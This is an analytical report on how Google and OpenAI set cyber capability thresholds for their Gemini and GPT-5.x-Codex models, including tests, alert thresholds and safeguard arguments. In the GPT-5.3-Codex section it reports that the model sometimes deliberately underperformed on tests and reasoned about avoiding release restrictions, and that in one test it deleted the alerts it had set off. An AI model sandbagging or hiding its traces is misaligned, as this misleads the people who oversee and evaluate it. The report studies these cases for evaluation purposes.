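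Murray and colleagues also oppose basing decisions on their present figures, so the two positions differ mainly on whether publishing rough numbers is useful. The Cybench pilot suggests that it is, because the pilot exposed a specific disagreement about what capture-the-flag challenges prove, which a threshold stated in words could have hidden. This is a good reason to publish estimates with their ranges, though it only weakly supports using any of them as a pass/fail threshold.

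Better data could show whether numerical thresholds are workable. The most direct evidence would come from randomised uplift trials on realistic attack steps. If researchers also ran the benchmarks on the AI models used in these trials, they could check whether higher scores predict greater uplift. Such trials could include amateurs and professionals, but are unlikely to include a state's intelligence service.

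Estimating the baseline without AI requires records of failed attacks as well as successful ones. Ten known break-ins could mean a success rate of 50% or 1%, depending on whether attackers made 20 attempts or 1,000. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so security companies and insurers would probably have to share confidential data. AI developers could add records of how often criminals use their models and for which steps of an attack.

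Modellers could then predict quantities that change within months, such as the number of ransomware attempts against small companies or the share that succeed. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest updating confidence in a safety case with safety indicators collected after release. If predictions based on test scores repeatedly beat simple extrapolation from past trends, the case for numerical thresholds would be much stronger. If they did no better, Goemans and colleagues' caution would be justified, at least for the benchmarks in use.

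A quantitative model that accurately predicted the harm from common cyberattacks could still be wrong about the worst ones. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so no one could check a model's predictions at that scale.

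## Google's alert threshold for Gemini models

Developers test their models at intervals, so a model can pass a capability threshold between tests. Google tries to prevent this by setting a lower alert threshold as a warning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy on severe risks from AI that dates from May 2024, is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each with an alert threshold below it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google considers it possible that a model will reach the CCL before the next assessment. OpenAI calls its similar warning level a canary threshold.

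The alert threshold allows for progress between tests. Google also leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and in its understanding of how attacks happen. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it classes the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. In 2025, it initially put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this class for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but after further analysis concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

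### From cost savings to expected harm

Version 2 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) had two cyber CCLs, both based on cost. Version 3 (September 2025) replaced them with a single CCL based on harm. Version 3.1 (2026) kept the new wording but recommended stronger protection for the weights of a model at that level.

| Version | What a model must do to reach a cyber CCL | Baseline for comparison | Security level for weights |
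|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (February 2025) | Autonomy: "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Uplift: significantly assist high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost at least tenfold | For uplift, the AI tools of 2024 | 2 |
| 3 (September 2025) | Give attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | 2 |
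| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as version 3 | No generative AI | 2+ |

The security levels follow a RAND scale for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

A model can meet the new standard without meeting the old one, or the reverse. Suppose a model halves the cost of a type of attack that already causes $5 billion of damage a year, and attackers respond by carrying out twice as many. The model adds $5 billion of harm a year, yet it would not have met the old tenfold standard. Suppose another model cuts the cost of a different attack to a tenth, but attackers can't carry out more of them because there are few suitable targets. That model would have met the old standard while adding little harm.

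Expected harm is closer to what a safety policy is meant to limit, which is the reason Google DeepMind gives for the change. But the framework puts no figure on "severe scale", whereas the earlier tenfold saving gave outsiders a number to argue about. The tests still measure attackers' savings, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro includes no estimate of how much harm those savings would add.

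Version 3 also measures uplift against a world without generative AI instead of against the tools of 2024, which makes any given model look more helpful to attackers. Removing the autonomy level has the opposite effect. In version 2, Google had reasoned that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but that automation would make such attacks much cheaper and stolen weights could allow them at scale. Under the newer wording, help with these attacks counts only if they are "high impact" and the added harm is severe. The 2025 extortion campaign against 17 victims is closer to what the removed level described than to the newer wording.

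Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A TCL marks a lower level of harm, while an alert threshold marks how soon a model might reach a CCL. TCLs also have firmer consequences than alert thresholds, because Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before releasing a model that has reached a TCL for misuse.

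Google set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyberattacks. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, summarised the update as tracking some risks earlier and committing to a higher security standard for misuse. Only the higher security standard applies to cyberattacks. The lack of a cyber TCL is odd, because most damaging cyberattacks so far have caused significant but not severe harm. A cyber TCL could have covered attacks like the one on Change Healthcare, or restored something like the old autonomy level.

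### The decisions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that they had not reached the CCL, which at the time required the tenfold saving. According to its later report, the Gemini 2.5 models scored 6 out of 12 on the hard single-bottleneck challenges. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May of that year, deferred the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available, so the fullest account of the tests came after people had begun using the preview.

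In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the same 12 challenges, two of them using unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. This was the cautious choice, but even without those two, the score of nine would have been well above earlier models' scores. By then, the company had retired its other cyber tests because they added little information.

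Gemini 3 Pro was again above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind placed it below the CCL mainly because it completed none of the 13 simulated end-to-end attacks. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but still had more trouble with hard tasks than easy ones. The company considered this consistent with its own results.

If the 13 challenges are a random sample of realistic attacks, the score of zero is compatible with a model that could complete about one such attack in five, given the same number of attempts. A model that could solve a share *q* of all such attacks has a (1 − *q*)¹³ chance of solving none of the 13, which is 5% when *q* is about 21%. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary.

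A more serious problem is that the CCL concerns uplift, which a model can provide without completing an attack alone. A skilled group could use Gemini 3 Pro for the bottlenecks and do the rest itself. Google DeepMind accepts that even partial automation of key skills can reduce attackers' costs, and the model's score of 11 out of 12 suggests that it can automate a good deal of this work. Its failure to complete whole attacks is therefore poor evidence that it can't help a team of attackers, even though it is good evidence that the model can't replace the team.

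The two sets of challenges also don't show how close the model was to the CCL, because it solved nearly all of one set and none of the other. The number of stages it completed in each of the 13 attacks would be more informative, since a model that usually fails at the last stage is much closer to success than one that fails at the first.

According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' archive entry on Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, but it also reached only the alert threshold and not the CCL. Google kept its safeguards in place. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so they could have shown very little of the newer model's improvement.

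### Gemini 4

Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the cyber CCL and evaluates how well its safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks.

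On 28 October, Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that defenders again got the model first.

Google also applied safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro, which it had placed below the CCL, so giving defenders early access does not establish that either model reached that level. But a version without guardrails won't refuse harmful requests, so if the model could do serious damage, the release's safety depends on Google's vetting of users and on the users' own security. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google can count a small, private release as less risky than a public one. It may also skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its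 internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

### How large a margin should be

Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its CCLs and gives no formula for the distance between them. If evaluators measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, a simple formula is

*A* = *C* / (*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*))

Here *A* is the alert threshold, *C* is the capability threshold, *e* is the factor by which tests may understate a model's ability, *t* is the time until the next test, and *d* is the time ability takes to double.

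Suppose the capability threshold is a 16-hour task, a model's true ability may be 1.5 times what the tests show, and the next test is six months away. At the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, ability grows 2.4-fold in six months. Multiplying by 1.5 for measurement error gives 3.6, so the alert threshold should be at 4.4 hours. That is little more than a quarter of the capability threshold, so the gap between the two is much larger than "marginally earlier" suggests.

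| Doubling time | Time until next test | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 6.3 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3 months | 6.9 hours |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 4.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 12 months | 1.8 hours |

If the developer needs three months to build safeguards after a warning, it should add those months to the time until the next test. With six months between tests and the faster doubling time, this lowers the alert threshold to 2.8 hours.

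Google has no fixed testing schedule, so it can't look up *t*. It assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, and reassesses later versions only if their abilities have risen materially and it believes the rise could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Progress is also uneven. If a new generation tripled the length of task a model could complete, a model just below the 4.4-hour alert could have a successor that scored 13 hours and could actually complete tasks of almost 20 hours. A margin based on average progress would be too small in that case, so a cautious developer would use the largest jump it has seen between generations.

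The same arithmetic suggests a limit on how long a developer's models should remain between the two thresholds. Starting from 4.4 hours, steady progress would bring them to about 11 hours after six months and 26 hours after a year, well past the capability threshold. If they stay between the thresholds for much longer, progress has slowed, the alert was set too low or the capability threshold has moved. Google's models were still in between at Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google had rewritten the cyber CCL in the meantime. The rewrite may have raised the capability threshold, but a cautiously low alert threshold could also explain the delay, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

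### What an alert commits Google to

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but the framework does not specify which ones Google must apply after an alert. If Google finds that the model has not reached any CCL, it treats the risk as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to severe harm. This is an inability argument, and Google can make it for any number of releases above the alert threshold.

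The obligations are firmer at the CCL, where Google must write a safety case and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before external release. Google may still take into account that a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. The CCL could therefore constrain Google less once other companies have released models at that level.

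In response to the alerts, Google DeepMind kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. It had also developed the 13 harder challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy for models. These were sensible responses, but the framework did not require them.

Successive versions have also weakened the possible responses to an alert. In version 2, Google wrote that if available safeguards might not be sufficient, it could put release or further development "on hold". Version 3 dropped that sentence. Under version 3.1, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, Google's response may include changing the alert threshold. There is a reasonable case for this, because an alert that every new model sets off is no longer informative. But a developer that can change the threshold after a model reaches it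 needs to show that the model is still far from the CCL, and the Gemini 3 Pro results could not establish that distance.

Revising the framework can also end an alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3 of the framework. Google DeepMind said the updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be correct, but because the standard had changed, the lack of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro is not clear evidence that it was less dangerous.

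Under the AI Security Institute's standard for inability arguments near a threshold, Google should publish a safeguard argument when a model reaches the alert threshold, without waiting for it to reach the CCL. Buhl and colleagues would also want Google to explain why a model just below the CCL poses no unacceptable risk, which is difficult without a figure for "severe scale".

Cybersecurity experts currently review the test results to judge whether a model that has reached the alert threshold has also reached the CCL. Google DeepMind has not said how many of the 13 simulated attacks a model would have to complete for the experts to conclude that it has. Setting that number before testing would make the decision easier to check. An uplift trial with skilled professionals would be a stronger test, because it would measure the uplift that the CCL is supposed to limit.

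## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and OpenAI's warning of December 2025

In November 2025, the same month Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its cyber CCL, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for software engineering, below its own High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the most cyber-capable the company had deployed, but justifies the decision with an inability argument. Three weeks later, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach the High threshold.

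### What High requires

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's main concern is a much larger volume of familiar attacks, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI is also concerned that a model with these skills might get past the sandboxes and monitoring used to control it if it could work for long periods without direction.

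OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not need to meet these standards for cybersecurity because OpenAI placed it below High. OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests for malware and monitored its use, but the argument for that placement does not depend on those protections.

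### The three tests and their limits

OpenAI used one test for each of the three skills it had drawn from past incidents: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.

OpenAI tested exploits with public capture-the-flag challenges that an in-house expert had rated as professional level. Each requires at least two linked steps, and copying a textbook example is not enough. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, without telling the model what the flaw was or showing it the source code. Its experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so OpenAI was mainly interested in how regularly the model found them. It tested automation with its own Cyber Range, a group of simulated networks in which the model receives an abstract goal, plans an attack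 and links several weaknesses.

| Test | Limits that OpenAI acknowledges | Result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Isolated skills and pre-scripted attack paths, not a realistic campaign | 76%, with 12 attempts per challenge |
| CVE-Bench | Web applications only; flaws in operating systems matter more | 80%, with one attempt per challenge |
| Cyber Range | No defences or monitoring that could disrupt the attack; less clutter than a real network | Six of eight scenarios passed, one partly passed |

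In the partly passed scenario, the model used a misconfiguration that the designers had not intended, so OpenAI did not give it full credit. Google DeepMind had taken a more cautious approach with Gemini 3 Pro, counting its shortcuts as successes because a real attacker can use any weakness that works.

Because of the tests' limits, OpenAI considers excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Treating success as insufficient is reasonable, since a model that can attack an undefended simulation may fail against a company with a security team. Requiring success on every test is harder to justify, because a model that was mediocre at attacking web applications would stay below High even if it excelled at finding flaws in operating systems, which OpenAI considers more important.

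Requiring success on all three tests also makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model is at the High level, but each test has an independent 20% chance of missing this because of bad luck or weak elicitation. The chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or 51%, so the rule would leave the model below High about half the time. OpenAI was more cautious in biology, where in December 2025 it treated GPT-5.2 as High despite having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

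OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on both the CTFs and CVE-Bench, but did not publish the scores needed to pass. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far short the model's 80% on CVE-Bench fell.

### Why consistency matters

OpenAI kept the model below High mainly because its performance on CVE-Bench was not consistent enough. The company argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with cyber operations on the scale that defines High.

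OpenAI reported the CTF and CVE-Bench results using different measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, and pass@12 is the chance that it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@12 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². Under that assumption, a model with a pass@1 of 20% has a pass@12 of about 93%.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 12 attempts | Success against all of ten targets, with one attempt at each |
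|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 93% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 60% |

A model that succeeds 20% of the time scores almost as high on pass@12 as one that succeeds 95% of the time, but the difference matters to an attacker who needs to avoid detection. Suppose each failed attempt has a one in four chance of alerting the victim, and successful attempts go unnoticed. A model with a 20% success rate would get in before setting off an alarm half the time, while one with an 80% success rate would do so 94% of the time. If an alarm at one company led every other target to block the attack, the less reliable model would have a 0.1% chance of getting into ten companies undetected, compared with 55% for the more reliable model.

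OpenAI's Fouad Matin similarly told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, that models' ability to work for long periods was driving the increase in risk. But he said the resulting brute-force attacks, which try many possibilities, would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment.

This argument is much weaker when failed attempts have almost no consequences for the attacker. Someone looking for a zero-day can often install the software on their own computer and let a model make a thousand attempts without the eventual victims noticing. Even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the model would almost certainly find the flaw, and the attacker could then use the same exploit repeatedly. OpenAI's definition of High includes discovering vulnerabilities, and a measure like pass@12 is more informative about that ability than pass@1.

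CVE-Bench is also an imperfect test of consistency, because a consistent model and an inconsistent one can get the same score. A model would score 79% if it solved 27 of the 34 challenges every time and never solved the other seven, or if it solved each challenge 79% of the time. Readers could tell these cases apart if OpenAI published how often the model solved each challenge.

### Conflicting results and elicitation

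OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement over GPT-5, which the company had released in August 2025, but tests by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) did not.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional CTFs | 27% | 76% |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range, scenarios run on both models | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Irregular's easy challenges | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
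| Irregular's medium challenges | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Irregular's hard challenges | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular judged the newer model to be about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the results did not suggest it could meet either part of OpenAI's definition of High. The newer model solved three fewer of the 41 challenges, a difference small enough to be chance, but its lack of improvement is surprising.

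One likely explanation is compaction, a feature that lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Long attacks produce a lot of text, and a model without compaction may lose track or run out of room. OpenAI allowed up to ten context windows in its own tests and considered compaction a major cause of the higher scores. Irregular had access to the necessary software but lacked time to experiment with it extensively.

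Some evidence supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a newer general-purpose model that OpenAI considered about as capable in cybersecurity, scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI pointed to the older model's ability to work across several context windows. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' ability to work independently, tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction and did not find a significant improvement over its usual setup. METR was not testing hacking, so its result is only indirect evidence. The choice of challenges could also matter, because OpenAI's CTFs were public and the model might have seen solutions during training, which would have inflated its score.

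Irregular used compaction when it tested the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in December. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports average success rates of 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 37% and 41%. The rate for evading detection rose only from 43% to 49%. The scores rose even though Irregular left out the easy challenges this time, but OpenAI found only an incremental improvement on CVE-Bench. Better elicitation probably explains much of the increase in Irregular's tests, although the model had also changed.

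The testing software also affects scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68% on network attacks and 75% on vulnerabilities when Irregular later ran its challenges with its own agent software. AISI (the AI Security Institute) spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to a leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup could also match an earlier level of performance with about 13% as much text. XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated security testing, reported that GPT-5's performance more than doubled inside its platform. XBOW has a commercial interest in that result, but a well-funded attacker could also build specialised tools.

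These differences matter because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on ability. Results can therefore show that a model has reached a threshold, but they can rule that out only if testers have good reason to think that more effort would add little. Irregular did not have good reason to think so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its tests gave OpenAI's decision only weak outside support.

Refusals can lower scores too. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in one of the biology tests. OpenAI did not publish refusal rates for the cyber tests, so it is unclear whether refusals affected those scores.

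OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed all the evidence and recommended against classifying the model as High. It also recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards and continued attention to elicitation by outside testers. The group evidently thought the model was below the threshold but did not expect the existing tests to remain adequate for long.

### The warning of 10 December

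OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High threshold. It cited the rise in CTF scores from 27% to 76% in three months and expected the trend to continue. OpenAI had already predicted in November that its models would cross the threshold soon. In December it also committed to preparing before a test result required it to, including through better monitoring and a programme to give trusted defenders access to stronger capabilities.

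This resembled an alert threshold, but OpenAI did not tie it to a test score. That made it less precise in principle than Google's system, although Google does not publish alert scores for its models either.

The announcement also described High differently from the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Ability | *Preparedness Framework* | December announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Develop working zero-day exploits that can attack well-defended systems remotely |
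| Carrying out operations | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | "Meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems |

The December standard for exploits is harder to meet, because a known flaw in a poorly maintained server can be operationally relevant without being a zero-day in a well-defended system. The December wording is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which also refers to zero-day exploits.

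The standard for operations is easier to meet because a model can assist an attack without automating it. This partly answers the objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could replace them.

In the GPT-5.2 system card of 11 December, OpenAI presented the new description as what the framework's definition means "concretely". A week later, it used only the framework's definition for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two are not equivalent, and the difference affects the reasoning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Inconsistency is a good reason to place a model below High if High requires automation, but it matters less if meaningful assistance is enough, because a skilled attacker can discard failed attempts and use one that works. A model that succeeds one time in five could be very useful to such an attacker.

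OpenAI's three tests did not measure this kind of help, because the model worked alone. Irregular also inferred from automated challenges when it judged that the model would provide only limited assistance. As with Gemini 3 Pro, an uplift trial would have provided more direct evidence. The Safety Advisory Group had suggested in November that OpenAI consider ways of evaluating cyber harm beyond the two in its framework, but did not specify any.

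### Two more models below High

One day after the warning, OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.2 models did not have a "plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold. This is compatible with the warning, since a company can prepare for a possibility and then rule it out by testing. But the conclusion was very confident for one based on results that OpenAI itself called lower bounds, especially since GPT-5.2 Thinking was about as capable as a model the company had placed close to the threshold.

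GPT-5.2-Codex followed on 18 December. It achieved OpenAI's best CTF result to date and scored 87% on CVE-Bench, but OpenAI again judged it too inconsistent for High. On an expanded Cyber Range, it passed eight of 11 scenarios, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine. It failed two that the older model had passed and passed one that the older model had failed, again by an unintended route.

These differences are weak evidence about which model was more capable. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted a single success as a pass. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 56% chance of passing, so two equally capable models would get different results on such a scenario about half the time. The scoring is also a poor measure of consistency, because one success in 16 attempts counts as much as 16. A failure is informative but not conclusive, because a model that succeeds 17% of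 the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

The best evidence for keeping GPT-5.2-Codex below High was that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a multi-stage attack, keep to constraints and recover when something goes wrong. Such tests were becoming more important because, as Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* explained, recent models were starting to saturate older single-task tests.

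Irregular estimated that, including failed runs, GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 per success on the vulnerability challenges it solved and $32.80 on the simulated network attacks. At these prices, computing costs would not stop an attacker from making up for the model's inconsistency with more attempts. The risk of detection might deter the attacker, but only in attacks where the victim can see the failures.

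AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on the same day. The report covered models released up to October 2025, so it did not include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.2-Codex. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023, and one was the first to complete an expert-level task. The length of task that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

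AISI also found that models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. In one cyber range with nine flags, it reported results for the first three, each tested separately. Models were getting better at the easiest, but success rates on the other two remained low. This supports OpenAI's view that models skilled at individual tasks could not yet reliably automate whole attacks. But the rapid progress and the gains from better tools suggest that the remaining margin was small and hard to measure.

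OpenAI had expected a model to reach High soon, and in early 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, three percentage points more than GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about one challenge out of 34.

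## GPT-5.3-Codex and the move from inability to safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. The model had passed every canary (alert) threshold on OpenAI's three cyber tests, which were professional CTFs, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule High out, and it needed a safeguard argument to justify the release.

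### Reversing the burden of proof

In November and December 2025, OpenAI kept models below High because the evidence did not show that they had reached it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it responded to similar uncertainty by adding safeguards and treating the model as High, the approach it had already taken in biology. OpenAI still held that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so it could have argued that the case was unproven or asked for deeper research first.

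This is sensible because leaving out needed safeguards can be much more costly than adding unneeded ones. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $50 million in lost business and would prevent $1 billion of the $2 billion in harm that an unprotected High model would cause. They are worth adding if the chance that the model is High exceeds 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would leave many dangerous models unprotected.

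The reversal applied only to a model that had passed all three tests, so OpenAI could still have missed a High model that failed one. OpenAI's public message was also less careful than its technical one. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", without mentioning any doubt.

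Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo did not report this behaviour on hacking tests. But if a model might underperform deliberately, a failed test is weaker evidence of inability. A misleadingly low score matters less when the developer already treats the model as High.

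### How much had changed since December

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional CTFs | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios (53%) | 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) |
| Irregular's network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's vulnerability challenges | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | 52% | 53% |
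| CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

The difference on CVE-Bench, about three attempts out of 102, could easily be due to chance. A real improvement of that size would raise the probability of ten successes in a row from 25% to 35%, but the test is too small to show whether the improvement is real.

The Cyber Range results changed more. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed by exploiting a flaw, which OpenAI later fixed. If the two models were equally capable, there would still be an 11% chance of GPT-5.3-Codex doing better on at least five of the six scenarios where their results differed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five newly passed scenarios in November.

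The model's behavior in those scenarios is more persuasive than the count. In one, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them key technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex identified the unusual program, worked out how it functioned and exploited it without help. In another, it set off too many alerts, then found an oversight in the test setup that let it delete them. It failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the oversight. Work by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closer than any CTF score to showing the ability OpenAI's threshold describes. CAISI used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software and saw it still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

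Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with a change in status. OpenAI had said in December that GPT-5.2 Thinking had no plausible chance of being High, yet it matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, scoring 100% on network attacks, 80% on vulnerabilities and 53% on evasion. Irregular used different agent software for the two models, which may explain some of the gap. Failure on CyScenarioBench had been the best evidence for keeping GPT-5.2-Codex below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it just as completely. That failure carried less weight once OpenAI was asking whether it could rule High out.

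OpenAI did not publish the canary thresholds, but the scores give some clues. Since the two Codex models performed equally well on the CTFs, GPT-5.2-Codex had presumably already passed the CTF threshold. OpenAI had kept it below High because it lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench was meant to measure. If the CVE-Bench score alone decided the matter, the cut-off lay between 87% and 90%, and a difference of about three attempts changed the model's status. If OpenAI also judged consistency from the Cyber Range, the change in status had a firmer basis but depended less on a score fixed in advance. Either way, the small differences give more reason to question OpenAI's confidence in December than its caution in February.

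### What a safeguard argument has to establish

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from the AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer could argue at this point. The hypothetical developer accepts that its model would give attackers real help without safeguards. It then has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit, comparable to the harm from a less capable model without safeguards.

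The case first needs a defined attacker. In the example, experts conclude that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Novices are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer then measures the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represent the harmful project, and a red team tries to get useful answers from the protected model. The developer tracks how many requests each tester gets answered over time. Testers who trigger a ban keep their accounts so that the main test can continue. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to regain access, and the developer adds that time to the tester's total for each ban. The testers should be more skilled than the attackers, have at least the same resources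 and earn large rewards for success.

An "uplift model" turns this effort into an estimate of harm. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model can make *Q* harmful requests per unit of time, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q*. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time *E*(*r*), then

*p*(safeguarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unrestricted, *r*/*Q*)

where *p* is the chance of success after a given amount of time. The attacker eventually reaches the same chance of success, but some attackers give up first. The developer averages *p* over the time that attackers are willing to invest, then works out the added harm from the number of attempts and the damage per success, as in other quantitative risk models.

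In this invented example, 100 attackers try each year, each success causes $10 million of damage, and getting around the safeguards takes half of every attacker's time.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unrestricted model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
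| 24 weeks | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected harm per year | | $13 million | $80 million | $32 million |

The unrestricted model adds $67 million of harm a year and the safeguarded one adds $19 million. If the limit is $25 million, the developer can release the safeguarded model.

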